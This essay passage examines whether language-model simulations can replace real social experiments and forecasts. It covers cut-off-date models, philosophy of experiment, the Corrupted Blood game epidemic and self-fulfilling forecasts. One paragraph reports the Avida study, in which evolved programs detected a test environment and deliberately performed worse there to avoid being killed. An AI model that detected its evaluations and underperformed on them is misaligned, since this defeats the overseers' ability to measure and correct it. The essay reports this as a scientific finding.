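The advice also limits how useful simulations would be to Mill, who hoped to learn most from ways of life that differed from existing ones. Researchers could work towards such a way of life in steps. They could start with real communities that pool a tenth of their income, use the results to simulate communities that pool a fifth, and then found some of those as well. Simulations might reduce the number of real communities needed at each step, but researchers would still need some.

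Results from real communities aren't guaranteed to hold in new settings either. Even if the income-sharing village succeeds, a village with different people and poorer soil may fail, and the founders can't know whether it will unless they know why the first one succeeded. Horton and colleagues cite several studies in which trained social scientists were surprisingly poor at predicting the results of experiments, so a simulation may still be better than the founders' own guesses, even without a guarantee.

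### Practices that nobody has thought of

Suppose that in its fourth year the village ends its quarrels over holidays with a custom unlike any before it. This might be what the historian of economics Mary Morgan calls a confounding result, one that existing theory can't predict or explain. Three well-known arguments suggest that no simulation could have forecast it.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. His reasons were that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what they will discover only tomorrow. He thought this was also true of calculating machines, because a machine could not state its future results without first doing the work to reach them.

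This means that no one can forecast the village's fifth year if it depends on what the members learn in the first four. But a simulation could run through those four years in a night and come up with the custom itself. AI systems have likewise recently proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and nobody had to foresee the proofs.

Popper's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns predicting one's own discoveries, and the custom would be the villagers' discovery. But it does mean that nobody can say beforehand what the simulation will produce. If nothing new appears, the founders cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the simulation failed to produce it.

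Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, developed Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The speaker has now invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later. Predicting a radically new concept requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

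The argument allows vaguer predictions. A founder could reasonably predict that the villagers will find some way to stop quarrelling about holidays, without knowing what it will be. The argument also allows a simulation to invent something, since the speaker in MacIntyre's story does end up with a wheel.

The speaker does not learn whether anyone else would have invented the wheel in the next ten years. A simulation has the same limitation. If its agents invent a custom, the founders learn that the custom is possible, but they need further evidence to conclude that real villagers would invent it, or would keep it if someone suggested it.

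This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof is equally valid whether a person or a computer found it, and a program can check it line by line. But a custom works only if people accept it and keep following it, so the founders would need to check the simulated villagers' acceptance too.

Greater inventiveness could even make the agents worse stand-ins for people. Suppose a simulation runs the village 1,000 times, and in 600 runs the agents settle the holiday quarrels with an ingenious auction. If the agents are much better than people at designing auctions, the real villagers' chance of inventing this one may be close to zero, rather than the 60 per cent the founders could infer from the runs. A less inventive model would predict the villagers' behaviour better, although the founders might still want to use the auction.

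So inventive agents are more useful to founders looking for good ideas than to outsiders who want to know what people would do. The founders could offer the auction to real villagers and see whether they like it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, spread among many people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought that this kind of knowledge, by its nature, could not enter into statistics. A simulation that contains only recorded information will therefore lack much of the knowledge that makes a real community work.

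Language models have weakened this argument, because they learn from far more than statistics. Horton and colleagues mention that one author's father, who runs a construction company, claims that reading upside down helps him negotiate, since people often write the lowest or highest price they would accept on a sheet of paper in front of them. The researchers add that language models can now learn this trick because the story has been published. Interviewers could collect many more such details from the people who intend to join a village.

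Interviews can only collect what somebody already knows and can put into words. Before the village exists, nobody knows that the north field floods after two days of rain, or that two of the best workers can't stand each other. Inventing things does not help much, because no amount of reasoning will reveal which field floods. Reasoning is more useful in mathematics, where a problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it.

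Hayek's argument is therefore harder to answer than Popper's or MacIntyre's when the aim is to forecast what will happen in one village. It matters less to outsiders who want general lessons, since their own fields will be different. They could still learn something about how people who share everything cope with a bad harvest from a simulation in which the flooded field was made up.

### Testing simulations on the past

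Researchers could test a simulation against a past community instead of waiting years for the results of a new one. New Harmony, the cooperative community that Robert Owen founded in Indiana in 1825, broke down within about two years. A researcher could describe its settlers and constitution to a language model and see whether the simulated community broke down too. But the model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of New Harmony, so the model might be reproducing the known outcome rather than predicting it.

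Telling the model to forget what happened later doesn't reliably work. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later knowledge still affects a model's answers, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. A model told that the year is 1825 might never mention New Harmony's collapse but still make the settlers quarrelsome, because its training data includes so much about why communes fail.

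In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated how generously Americans treat supporters of their own party, and told their models the year. The extra money Democrats gave to fellow Democrats was nearly four times as large in a 2019 study as in a 2014 study. Simulated people with long life stories matched best, and one model reproduced most of the difference. But that model had learned from modern text, and the two studies were worded differently, so this is not evidence that a model from 2014 could have predicted the change.

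A better approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with English text published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several other such models, including the Ranke-4B family, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT was built to stop forecasts from drawing on later knowledge. Researchers could ask a model with a 1946 cut-off to predict the future of the kibbutzim, because its training text would not include how they later changed.

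Most tests so far have addressed simpler questions. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Many of those events would probably have surprised people in 1930 too, so talkie could be a poor forecaster and still represent those people well. A simulation of New Harmony would have to reproduce its settlers' hopes and also be able to show them failing, even though they presumably expected to succeed.

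Two experiments come closer to testing concepts that a model's records do not contain. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on texts from 1800 to 1875. The model explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Talkie did better when Levine and colleagues showed it examples of Python, a modern programming language. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the function that shifted the letters back. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, so this is modest evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar practice from a demonstration, but not that it could invent one.

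Cut-off dates are also hard to enforce. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, probably because its training text included misdated documents or introductions and footnotes added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence against one unless the model can answer correctly about events before the cut-off.

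A training-data cut-off also does not place a model in a particular year. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that talkie sometimes gives James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. A simulated settler might therefore combine the opinions of several generations.

The surviving texts also leave out most people. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes a proposal by the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues to have simulated Vikings and Romans play economic games. The researchers acknowledge that elites wrote most of what survives. The farm workers and craftsmen who joined New Harmony would be harder to simulate than the reformers who wrote about it.

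The models are still fairly weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were likely, but commercial models were better at writing answers, and none was fully convincing. Better scans of old books and larger models should help. For now, if a simulated New Harmony failed to predict the real community's breakdown, researchers could not tell whether the method was wrong or the model was too weak.

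Work on cut-off models has begun to move towards real forecasting. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes work by teams in Mannheim and Zurich on reconstructing past beliefs and forecasting elections. An election is an easier test than a commune, because its result is clear and there are many similar elections to learn from. For communities, researchers would need a large collection of founding documents and outcomes. It would have to include obscure communities that left few records, because famous successes and disasters alone would make a poor sample.

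Researchers can avoid leaks by predicting the behaviour of communities that have not started yet. Na and colleagues did something similar when they chose games whose results became public only after their models' training data ended. A researcher could publish a forecast on the day a village opens, save a copy of the model, and compare the forecast with the village after one year and again after five. The model would be out of date by then, but the comparison would show whether its forecasts got worse as the villagers' lives became less like the ones they had left.

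## Whether a simulation can surprise us as an experiment can

If the income-sharing village invents a custom that nobody foresaw, outsiders may also learn that their theory of how people settle quarrels is wrong. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that we can learn this kind of thing from experiments but not from models.

An economic experiment, she says, brings real people into an artificial setting, while a model is an artificial world made of something else, usually mathematics. The modeller chose everything in the model, so someone can trace even an odd result back to those choices and explain it. People in an experiment bring their own behaviour, which the experimenter did not choose and may not understand. A model can therefore surprise us, but only an experiment can produce a confounding result, one that existing theory can neither predict nor explain.

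### Chamberlin's market

Morgan's main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Each student received a card with the highest price they could pay as a buyer or the lowest they could accept as a seller, and then bargained with others one to one. Standard theory predicted that they would trade at the price where supply equals demand. Their average price was lower, and they made more sales than predicted. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

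A market can produce more sales when buyers and sellers bargain in pairs than when everyone trades at a single price. In a small market, four buyers will pay up to $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers want at least $9, $7, $5 and $3. At a single price of $6.50, only two buyers and two sellers would trade. But if the $10 buyer happens to meet the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $7 seller, and so on, all four pairs can make a deal.

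A computer simulation could also have produced part of what surprised Chamberlin, provided somebody had thought to write one without a single market price. Pairing these buyers and sellers at random would give 2.5 deals on average, which is more than two. If each pair split the difference, the average price would still be $6.50, so the lower price needs another explanation.

Morgan argues that an experiment can confound only if its rules leave participants a real choice. Otherwise the experimenter has settled the result in advance, a danger she calls over-taming. When a result is odd, experimenters first suspect their own set-up, so they repeat the experiment with other people and slightly different designs, and accept a new pattern of behaviour only if it keeps appearing. They came to accept cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma this way. The income-sharing village gives its members plenty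 of freedom, but nobody can easily repeat it with slight changes, so observers might never find out whether its strangest result was a fluke.

### Surprises from inside a model

In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) denies that experiments in general are better than simulations at surprising us or at supporting conclusions about the world.

On the second point she discusses 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski has bred from a single cell since 1988. In three of them, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold. Researchers concluded that the same thing might happen in *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory, an inference that is stronger because these bacteria are the same species or close relatives. The cells in the flasks also grew larger in sudden steps, and the researchers suggested that rare helpful mutations might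 explain similar jumps in the fossil record. That conclusion depends much more on whether the fossil creatures also lived in constant conditions and had few helpful mutations than on what they were made of.

Her best example of a surprising simulation is Avida, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. Its users wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed any mutant that did better than its parent. The population kept adapting anyway. The programs had evolved to detect the test's inputs and perform worse on them, which kept them alive.

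Morgan could reply that the researchers found the cause by examining the programs, so the result was surprising but not confounding. Parke comes close to granting this, since she accepts that studies of physical systems are arguably better at revealing hidden mechanisms inside individuals. The geneticist Barbara McClintock was studying the colours of maize when she discovered that genes can move along a chromosome, a mechanism no one had put into the maize. A rule-based model can surprise researchers about how the group behaves, but the only mechanisms inside its agents are the ones somebody programmed.

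This is a large concession for experiments in living. The village's success could depend on whether people who share everything grow fond of one another or come to hate idlers, and that depends on what goes on inside individuals.

Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, distinguishes two sources of surprise. An experiment can surprise us by testing our ideas against new observations, while a simulation can surprise us by making explicit what we already know and combining the parts. Schelling's segregated board and the chain of departures from the five-member village were surprises of the second kind.

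Surprises like these can overturn a theory without any new observation. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) shows this with Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavier things fall faster. Suppose that a heavy ball falls at a speed of 8 and a light one at 4, and that we tie them together. The light ball should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. We can see the contradiction without dropping anything, although a follower of Aristotle could try to avoid it by insisting that the tied balls count as one object.

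The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that anyone surprised by a proof had not yet understood it. French and Murphy answer with Einstein's derivation of *E* = *mc*², which is only three pages long, too short for the surprise to come from losing track of the steps. The physicist Lise Meitner heard it in a lecture in 1909 and still remembered decades later how astonishing she had found it. French and Murphy argue that whether such a result confounds us depends on what we count as existing theory. Einstein's equation follows from special relativity, but it deeply disrupted the physics that most of his audience believed.

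Founders can use this kind of argument on their own plans. Suppose they promise the five members, the best-paid of whom earns $100 a day, that everyone will receive an equal share and nobody will lose money. Each share must then be at least $100, so the group's daily earnings would have to rise from $300 to at least $500. The founders can work out by arithmetic that the two promises conflict unless the members become far more productive, but not which promise the members would rather give up.

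### Holding other things equal

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defends experiment on different grounds. She accepts that simulations can surprise us, and she thinks it is a mistake to rest the case on what things are made of. Her claim concerns which method gives better grounds for an answer when everything else is equal. That requires four things:

- Both investigators ask the same definite question about the actual world. Exploring a topic or looking for ideas doesn't count.
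- Both start with the same background knowledge.
- Both are equally skilled, and skilled enough for the job.
- Both have the equipment they need, whether that is gold foil or computing power.

Roush's main example is an experiment in which the physicists Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged alpha particles at very thin gold foil to see how they scattered. The scattering depended on how positive charge is spread through an atom, which nobody then knew. Geiger and Marsden did not need to know, because real gold atoms already had the right arrangement. Someone simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to write an arrangement into the program. If they guessed, the result would only reflect their guess. If they tried several arrangements, they would get several answers and no way to choose between them. To put in the right one, they would need to know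 more than the experimenters did, so Roush concludes that simulation is always one step behind experiment.

Someone simulating the ten workers who shared their output has the same problem, because her forecast depends on how much she assumes they care about one another. Ten real workers would act on their actual feelings, so a researcher could simply weigh the crop without assuming how much they care.

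Roush adds a condition that also limits experiments. The thing tested must resemble the thing we want to know about in whatever unknown respect produces the result. Gold atoms are alike enough that a little foil can stand for all gold, but people often differ in ways that matter, so a drug that is safe for one group's livers may harm another's. Sharing a material isn't enough, since we learn little about a rubber tyre by testing a rubber ball. But one tyre is a good guide to others of the same model, even if the manufacturer keeps their composition secret. By the same condition, a village whose members volunteer to share is a poor guide to a country where the law makes everyone share.

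Roush agrees that a simulation is just as good as an experiment if nothing unknown affects the answer. Parke gives the example of swapping one atom for another in a familiar molecule, where chemists know enough to calculate how the bond angles will change.

Founders rarely choose between real and simulated villages with other things equal. They might be able to afford one real village or 1,000 simulated ones. Suppose that equal shares reduce work by five hours a week on average, but weather, feuds and other accidents typically move a single village's result by six hours in either direction. A simulation that is always off by three hours would then be closer to the average than a single real village more often than not. With 100 real villages, the typical error would shrink to 0.6 hours, making them much more accurate than the simulation. But the founders cannot know whether the simulation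 is off by three hours or 30 unless somebody has tried some real villages.

Roush thinks the principle matters even when an experiment is impossible, because people who forget what experiments can add will stop looking for ways to do them. She also gives the example of destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus, which would rule out experiments on questions nobody knows enough to simulate, including questions nobody has asked yet. Unusual communities are easier to bring back than an extinct virus, but a country that stopped permitting them because its simulations seemed good enough would also lose the chance to answer such questions.

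### Agents whose rules nobody wrote

Morgan and Roush both had in mind simulators who decide what goes into their models. Parke pointed out that a researcher may instead use a program that somebody else wrote, or one that a large team wrote and no single member fully understands. Language models are a much stronger example, because their makers choose the text and the training method, but no one writes a rule for how a villager reacts when her neighbour sleeps late. Simulated villagers could therefore behave in ways that contradict their makers' theories of human behaviour, and the makers might be unable to trace the result to anything they had chosen.

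This weakens Morgan's reason for saying that models cannot confound. It also removes the difficulty Roush's simulator faced. The researcher no longer has to fill in the unknown, because the language model supplies it, as the gold did in Geiger and Marsden's experiment.

But Geiger and Marsden learned about gold because they were using gold. A surprising result from a simulation is informative about people only if the simulated villagers resemble them in whatever way produced it, and a researcher who can't explain the result doesn't know what that way is. In Bin Tareaf's tests, listing two actions in the opposite order made one model far less cooperative. A researcher who had seen only one version could easily have mistaken a quirk of the model for a discovery about human nature.

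Experimenters guard against flukes by repeating experiments, and researchers can repeat a simulation with other prompts and models. How much this helps depends on how independent the models are. Suppose only one in ten surprising results is true of people, and a model shows a surprising result 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. If one model shows the result, the chance that it is true rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If three independent models all show it, the chance is 88 per cent. But if the three learned from the same text and always agree, the chance stays at 31 per cent. Real models are somewhere in between, since they share much of their training text.

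Simulators can also constrain their agents too much, as in the fake-news study whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Agents may be constrained even without such an instruction. Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, observe that language models trained on a field's literature already approximate what the field expects. If so, villagers simulated by such a model may tend to do what social scientists think villagers do, and they would be least likely to depart from a theory where it is wrong.

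Before running a simulated village, researchers could ask the model behind the agents to predict what will happen. If the agents then do something else, the difference may come from how they interacted, and the researchers can rerun parts of the simulation to find out. That would give them a specific hypothesis, but they would still have to test it on people to learn whether it is true of them.

### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

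On 13 September 2005, an update to the online game World of Warcraft started an epidemic that its designers had not intended. The episode fits neither of Morgan's categories neatly, because the world was artificial but real people controlled the characters. Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics*, argued that epidemiologists could learn from the outbreak.

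The update added a winged serpent called Hakkar, who could infect attackers with a disease called Corrupted Blood. The disease spread to anyone nearby. It was a nuisance to the powerful characters who were meant to fight Hakkar, but it quickly killed weaker ones. The designers expected it to stay in Hakkar's part of the game, but players could teleport to the crowded capital cities. They also put infected pets into storage and took them out in town, still infectious. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and soldiers caught the disease and passed it on without dying. Blizzard, the game's owner, tried and failed to quarantine infected players, then ended the outbreak by resetting the servers.

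Much of this was surprising only in Morgan's weaker sense. The pets and shopkeepers spread the disease because of rules that programmers had written for other reasons, and someone who simulated the whole game might have found the problem before the update was released.

Some players did things that nobody had programmed. Those whose characters could heal rushed to the worst-hit places to help. Lofgren and Fefferman think the healers may have prolonged the epidemic by keeping infected characters alive longer, and by catching the disease and carrying it elsewhere, though they may also have saved many of the characters they treated. Healers also revived weak characters, who then caught the disease and died again. The most ambitious epidemic simulations of the time had agents based on very detailed records of how people behave, but those records came from periods without an outbreak.

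Whether an outbreak grows could depend on the number of healers. Suppose that in a quiet district each infected character passes the disease to an average of 0.8 others before dying, so the outbreak shrinks. A healer keeps a patient alive and infectious for three times as long, so that patient infects an average of 2.4 others. If healers reach one patient in ten, the overall average is 0.96 and the outbreak still dies out. If they reach one in four, the average is 1.2 and it grows. A modeller can easily calculate this once somebody mentions healers, but only watching people will show what share of patients the healers reach.

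The rescues were not a confounding result, though. People often help others at some risk to themselves, and no theory of human behaviour had to change to explain it. The modellers had left it out. This fits Roush's account better than Morgan's. The game's designers did not need a theory of altruism to observe it, because the players were already altruistic. A language-model agent that played a healer today might well rush to help too. It would be harder to know whether the right proportion of agents did so, and the models' training data probably includes accounts of Corrupted Blood.

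Lofgren and Fefferman draw a stronger conclusion from the failed quarantine than their evidence supports. They say that numerical methods alone could not have predicted the failure accurately, because it resulted from human decisions. Time's article on *World of Warcraft* went further and concluded that no model can tell us whether real people will ignore infection-control rules. But Lofgren and Fefferman also blame the failure on how extremely contagious the disease was and on the fact that no part of the game could be sealed off, and they describe resistance from players only as more than likely. The first two causes might have been enough to make the quarantine fail, and an ordinary model could have included both.

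Better records might have settled the matter. Fefferman asked Blizzard to save its data on the outbreak, but Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus* reports that the company was too busy fixing the bug. She and Lofgren were left with little more than anecdotes from their own observations, players' online posts and interviews. Even the scale of the outbreak is unclear. They write that an estimated 4 million players encountered it, while *Epidemic models in online computer games* (2008) says it infected hundreds.

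Players may also behave differently in a real epidemic, because their characters come back to life and a rescue in the game takes much less courage. *Using video games to model real life outbreaks* (2015) adds that people who spread a disease in a game are having fun, so they may be a poor guide to bioterrorists. Lofgren and Fefferman acknowledge the problem but expect committed players to react roughly as they would in real danger, since many spend months working with friends in the game and care a great deal about what happens there. The outbreak is good evidence that some people will run towards an epidemic when death is temporary, but much weaker evidence of how many would do so if they could die.

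The founders of the village could borrow the method by building the village as an online game and inviting 200 people to farm, trade and share their earnings in it for a year. The players could do things that no programmer or language model had predicted, and none of them would have to sell a house to take part. But they could log off whenever a neighbour became unbearable, which members of a real village cannot do.

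## Reflexivity: forecasts that change what they forecast

The founders of the income-sharing village will probably show their simulation's results to potential recruits before anyone sells a house. Someone who reads that nine in ten of those invited will join may decide that the village is a safe choice, or that it will be too crowded. Either way, the forecast has changed the number it was supposed to predict. This is an example of reflexivity, in which beliefs and forecasts about people change what those people do.

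The Lucas critique is about people adjusting to a new rule, but reflexivity can matter even when the rule stays the same. Suppose two villages have identical constitutions and similar members, but one group has read that its village will last and the other that its village will collapse. The villages may turn out differently for that reason alone. The two problems overlap, since Lucas thought that policies work partly through what people expect, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats reflexivity as central to Lucas's critique. But a modeller who knew exactly how people respond to equal shares would still have to work out how they respond to the forecast.

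### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a story about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton remarks that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but the rumour about the bank came true because depositors acted on it.

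Merton's main concern was racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. This exclusion shut thousands of Black workers out of other jobs, and many took work as strikebreakers, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions later admitted them.

Merton required the original belief in a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead asks whether a different belief would have led to a different result. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause of the result. British drivers keep left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this is the reason, so keeping left is a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

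If a village collapses after a simulation produces a gloomy forecast, the forecast may have been right about the village's weaknesses, or it may have frightened away the people the village needed. The collapse would look the same in both cases, so people could easily credit the simulation with accuracy when its forecast had caused the collapse.

One way to tell the difference is to change what people believe and see what happens. Biggs describes an experiment by Salganik and Watts in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular. The founders could similarly show different forecasts to different groups of recruits. Biggs warns that such experiments probably understate the effect, because participants expect researchers to deceive them. In one study, a third of the people who were given a placebo and told it was a placebo still believed they had taken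 caffeine.

A forecast can also defeat itself. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) gives the example of people who expect a steep rise in prices. Firms invest and produce more, and the added supply makes prices rise less than people expected.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any authoritative public forecast would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. A forecaster could try to allow for people's reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

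### The answer from 1954

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecast can sometimes be correct even when it changes the outcome. They proved that at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps.

Suppose the founders of a commune with limited land have invited many people to join. They publicly forecast that a share *p* of those invited will join, and after hearing the forecast, a share *f*(*p*) do. Because people dislike crowding, a higher forecast leads fewer to join; assume that *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If the founders announce that 90 per cent will join, only 18 per cent do. If they correct the forecast to 18 per cent, about 76 per cent join.

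To find a forecast that comes true, the founders can set *p* equal to *f*(*p*). Then *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, so 1.8*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, which means that half will join if the founders announce that forecast.

A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, shows why this works for any continuous response. The forecast and the result are equal along the diagonal. At a forecast of 0, the result can't be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be above it. The response is an unbroken curve between these two results, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

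The founders do not have to reach this forecast by correcting their mistakes. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read their theorem as saying that successive corrections would eventually catch up with people's reactions. The corrections would catch up in the example, because each error is 80 per cent as large as the last. But if *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 90 per cent leads to an outcome of 10 per cent, a forecast of 10 per cent leads to an outcome of 90 per cent, and the corrections alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 50 per cent would still come true, and founders who knew how people would respond could announce it at the start.

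The difficult part is knowing how people will respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose half of those invited ignore the forecast, and 74 per cent of that half join regardless. The response becomes *f*(*p*) = 0.82 − 0.4*p*, and the forecast that comes true rises from 50 to about 59 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would now lead 62 per cent to join.

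Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for groups in which a significant share of people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. If people revise their expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. Commuters choosing a route every morning could revise their expectations this way, but people decide whether to sell their house and join a commune far less often.

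A forecast may also have little effect because people already expect what it predicts. The economist John Muth argued in 1961, in a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Making Sense of Rational Expectations* (2016), that firms' expectations tend to match the predictions of the relevant economic theory on average. If so, a public forecast would have no substantial effect. This is plausible for farmers who have sold many harvests, but less so for people who have never seen a village share its income.

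### Several right answers

Some people want to join only if others do, perhaps because a village needs enough families to keep a school open. Suppose that when the founders announce that a share *p* of people will join, the share who do is *f*(*p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*). The forecast comes true when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1, so the founders would be right if they announced that nobody, half or everyone would join.

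The founders therefore can't just publish the correct forecast, because there are three, and publishing any one of them would make it come true. A respected simulation company could forecast that nobody would join any village of this kind, and the forecast would prove correct because it stopped every such village from starting.

The middle answer is unstable if people can change their minds and the founders keep updating the forecast. A forecast that 60 per cent will join leads 65 per cent to join, a forecast of 65 per cent leads 72 per cent to join, and the numbers keep rising until nearly everyone joins. If the founders start with a forecast of 40 per cent, the numbers fall until almost nobody joins.

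These cases also weaken the claim that a simulation must be good because its forecasts come true. Suppose the founders believe that *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* and announce 50 per cent, which would be correct if they were right about *f*. The real response is 0.1 + 0.7*p*, so 45 per cent join. The forecast looks nearly right, but the only forecast that would have come true exactly is 33 per cent. The founders' error is small partly because their forecast persuaded more people to join.

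### No right answer

Suppose a council pays people's moving costs only if the forecast is that fewer than half will join. Everyone joins if they get the money, and nobody joins without it. Everyone therefore joins if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and nobody joins if it is 50 per cent or higher. No forecast comes true, because the response drops from 1 to 0 at *p* = 0.5 and skips the diagonal, where the share who join would equal the forecast.

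Institutions often use cut-offs like this. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

Even without a cut-off, the total can't vary quite continuously, because each person either joins or stays away. The cosmologist John Barrow made this objection to Simon's argument in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, saying that the theorem Simon used does not apply to discrete choices. Suppose there are 201 people, and a forecast that *k* will join leads 201 − *k* to join. A forecast of 100 brings 101, a forecast of 101 brings 100, and no whole number is right. Barrow is correct, but an error of one person in 201 would hardly matter to the founders. The error becomes serious when many people change their minds at the same point, as they do with the moving grant.

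Mathematics can't settle whether they do, because that depends on people and institutions. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a similar criticism, arguing that the real burden of Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical.

A correct forecast can also fail to exist in an economy that otherwise behaves well. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty in which a forecast only has to be statistically correct. Jordan found that even such a forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

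That result is awkward for simulations of whole societies, because much of their appeal is that they combine many kinds of data. But Jordan proved it for a model of exchange, and showed only that a correct forecast may not exist, so the founders can't tell from it whether one exists for their village.

### Accurate on average

Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may choose between forecasts at random can always be accurate on average, even when the response jumps. With the moving grant, she could toss a coin for each of many villages and announce a forecast of 49 per cent if it lands heads and 51 per cent if it lands tails. Everyone joins the villages with a forecast of 49 per cent, and nobody joins the others. The average forecast and the average result are both 50 per cent, although every single forecast is wrong by 51 percentage points.

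This meets the theorem's definition of accuracy under suitable tests. Let *x* stand for the known facts about a village, *p* for its forecast and *y* for the result, with *p* and *y* between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses a set of tests in advance. Each test *c*(*x*, *p*) gives every village a weight that can depend on its facts and its forecast. The forecasts are accurate to within *ε* if, for every test, the average of *c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*) lies between −*ε* and *ε*. This average uses results that the forecasts have influenced.

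A test that gives every village a weight of 1 checks only that the average forecast equals the average result. A test that gives farming villages a weight of 1 and all others 0 checks the same thing for farming villages. The coin-tossing forecaster would pass both, but would fail a test that counted only villages with a forecast of 49 per cent. Perdomo's worked method uses tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast, so two forecasts that are close enough together get nearly equal weights, and the errors on either side of the jump almost cancel out.

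The forecaster doesn't need to know the response beforehand. She publishes forecasts, observes the results and adjusts, then makes later forecasts by choosing at random among the forecasting rules she has used. The guaranteed limit on her error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the limit takes four times as many forecasts. By Perdomo's formula, it would take about 25,000 forecasts to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the average forecast is within 5 percentage points of the average result. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough in practice.

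The founders have only one village, and they can't count its 200 members as 200 separate cases. The theorem assumes that each result depends only on that case's own facts and forecast, but whether one villager stays will also depend on what the others have heard.

Forecasts that affect outcomes can be accurate on average and still be poor forecasts. In an example from Perdomo, adapted here to villages, a village's chance of survival is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is above 50 per cent. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and very slightly more is accurate on average, but about half the villages collapse and her forecasts don't show which ones will.

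The average squared difference between her forecasts and the results, counting survival as 1 and collapse as 0, is about 0.25. If she announced that every village was certain to survive, 99 per cent would survive and the average would drop to 0.01. If she announced that every village was certain to collapse, the average would also be 0.01, because 99 per cent would collapse. Both announcements would be equally accurate by this measure, although the founders care very much which one she makes.

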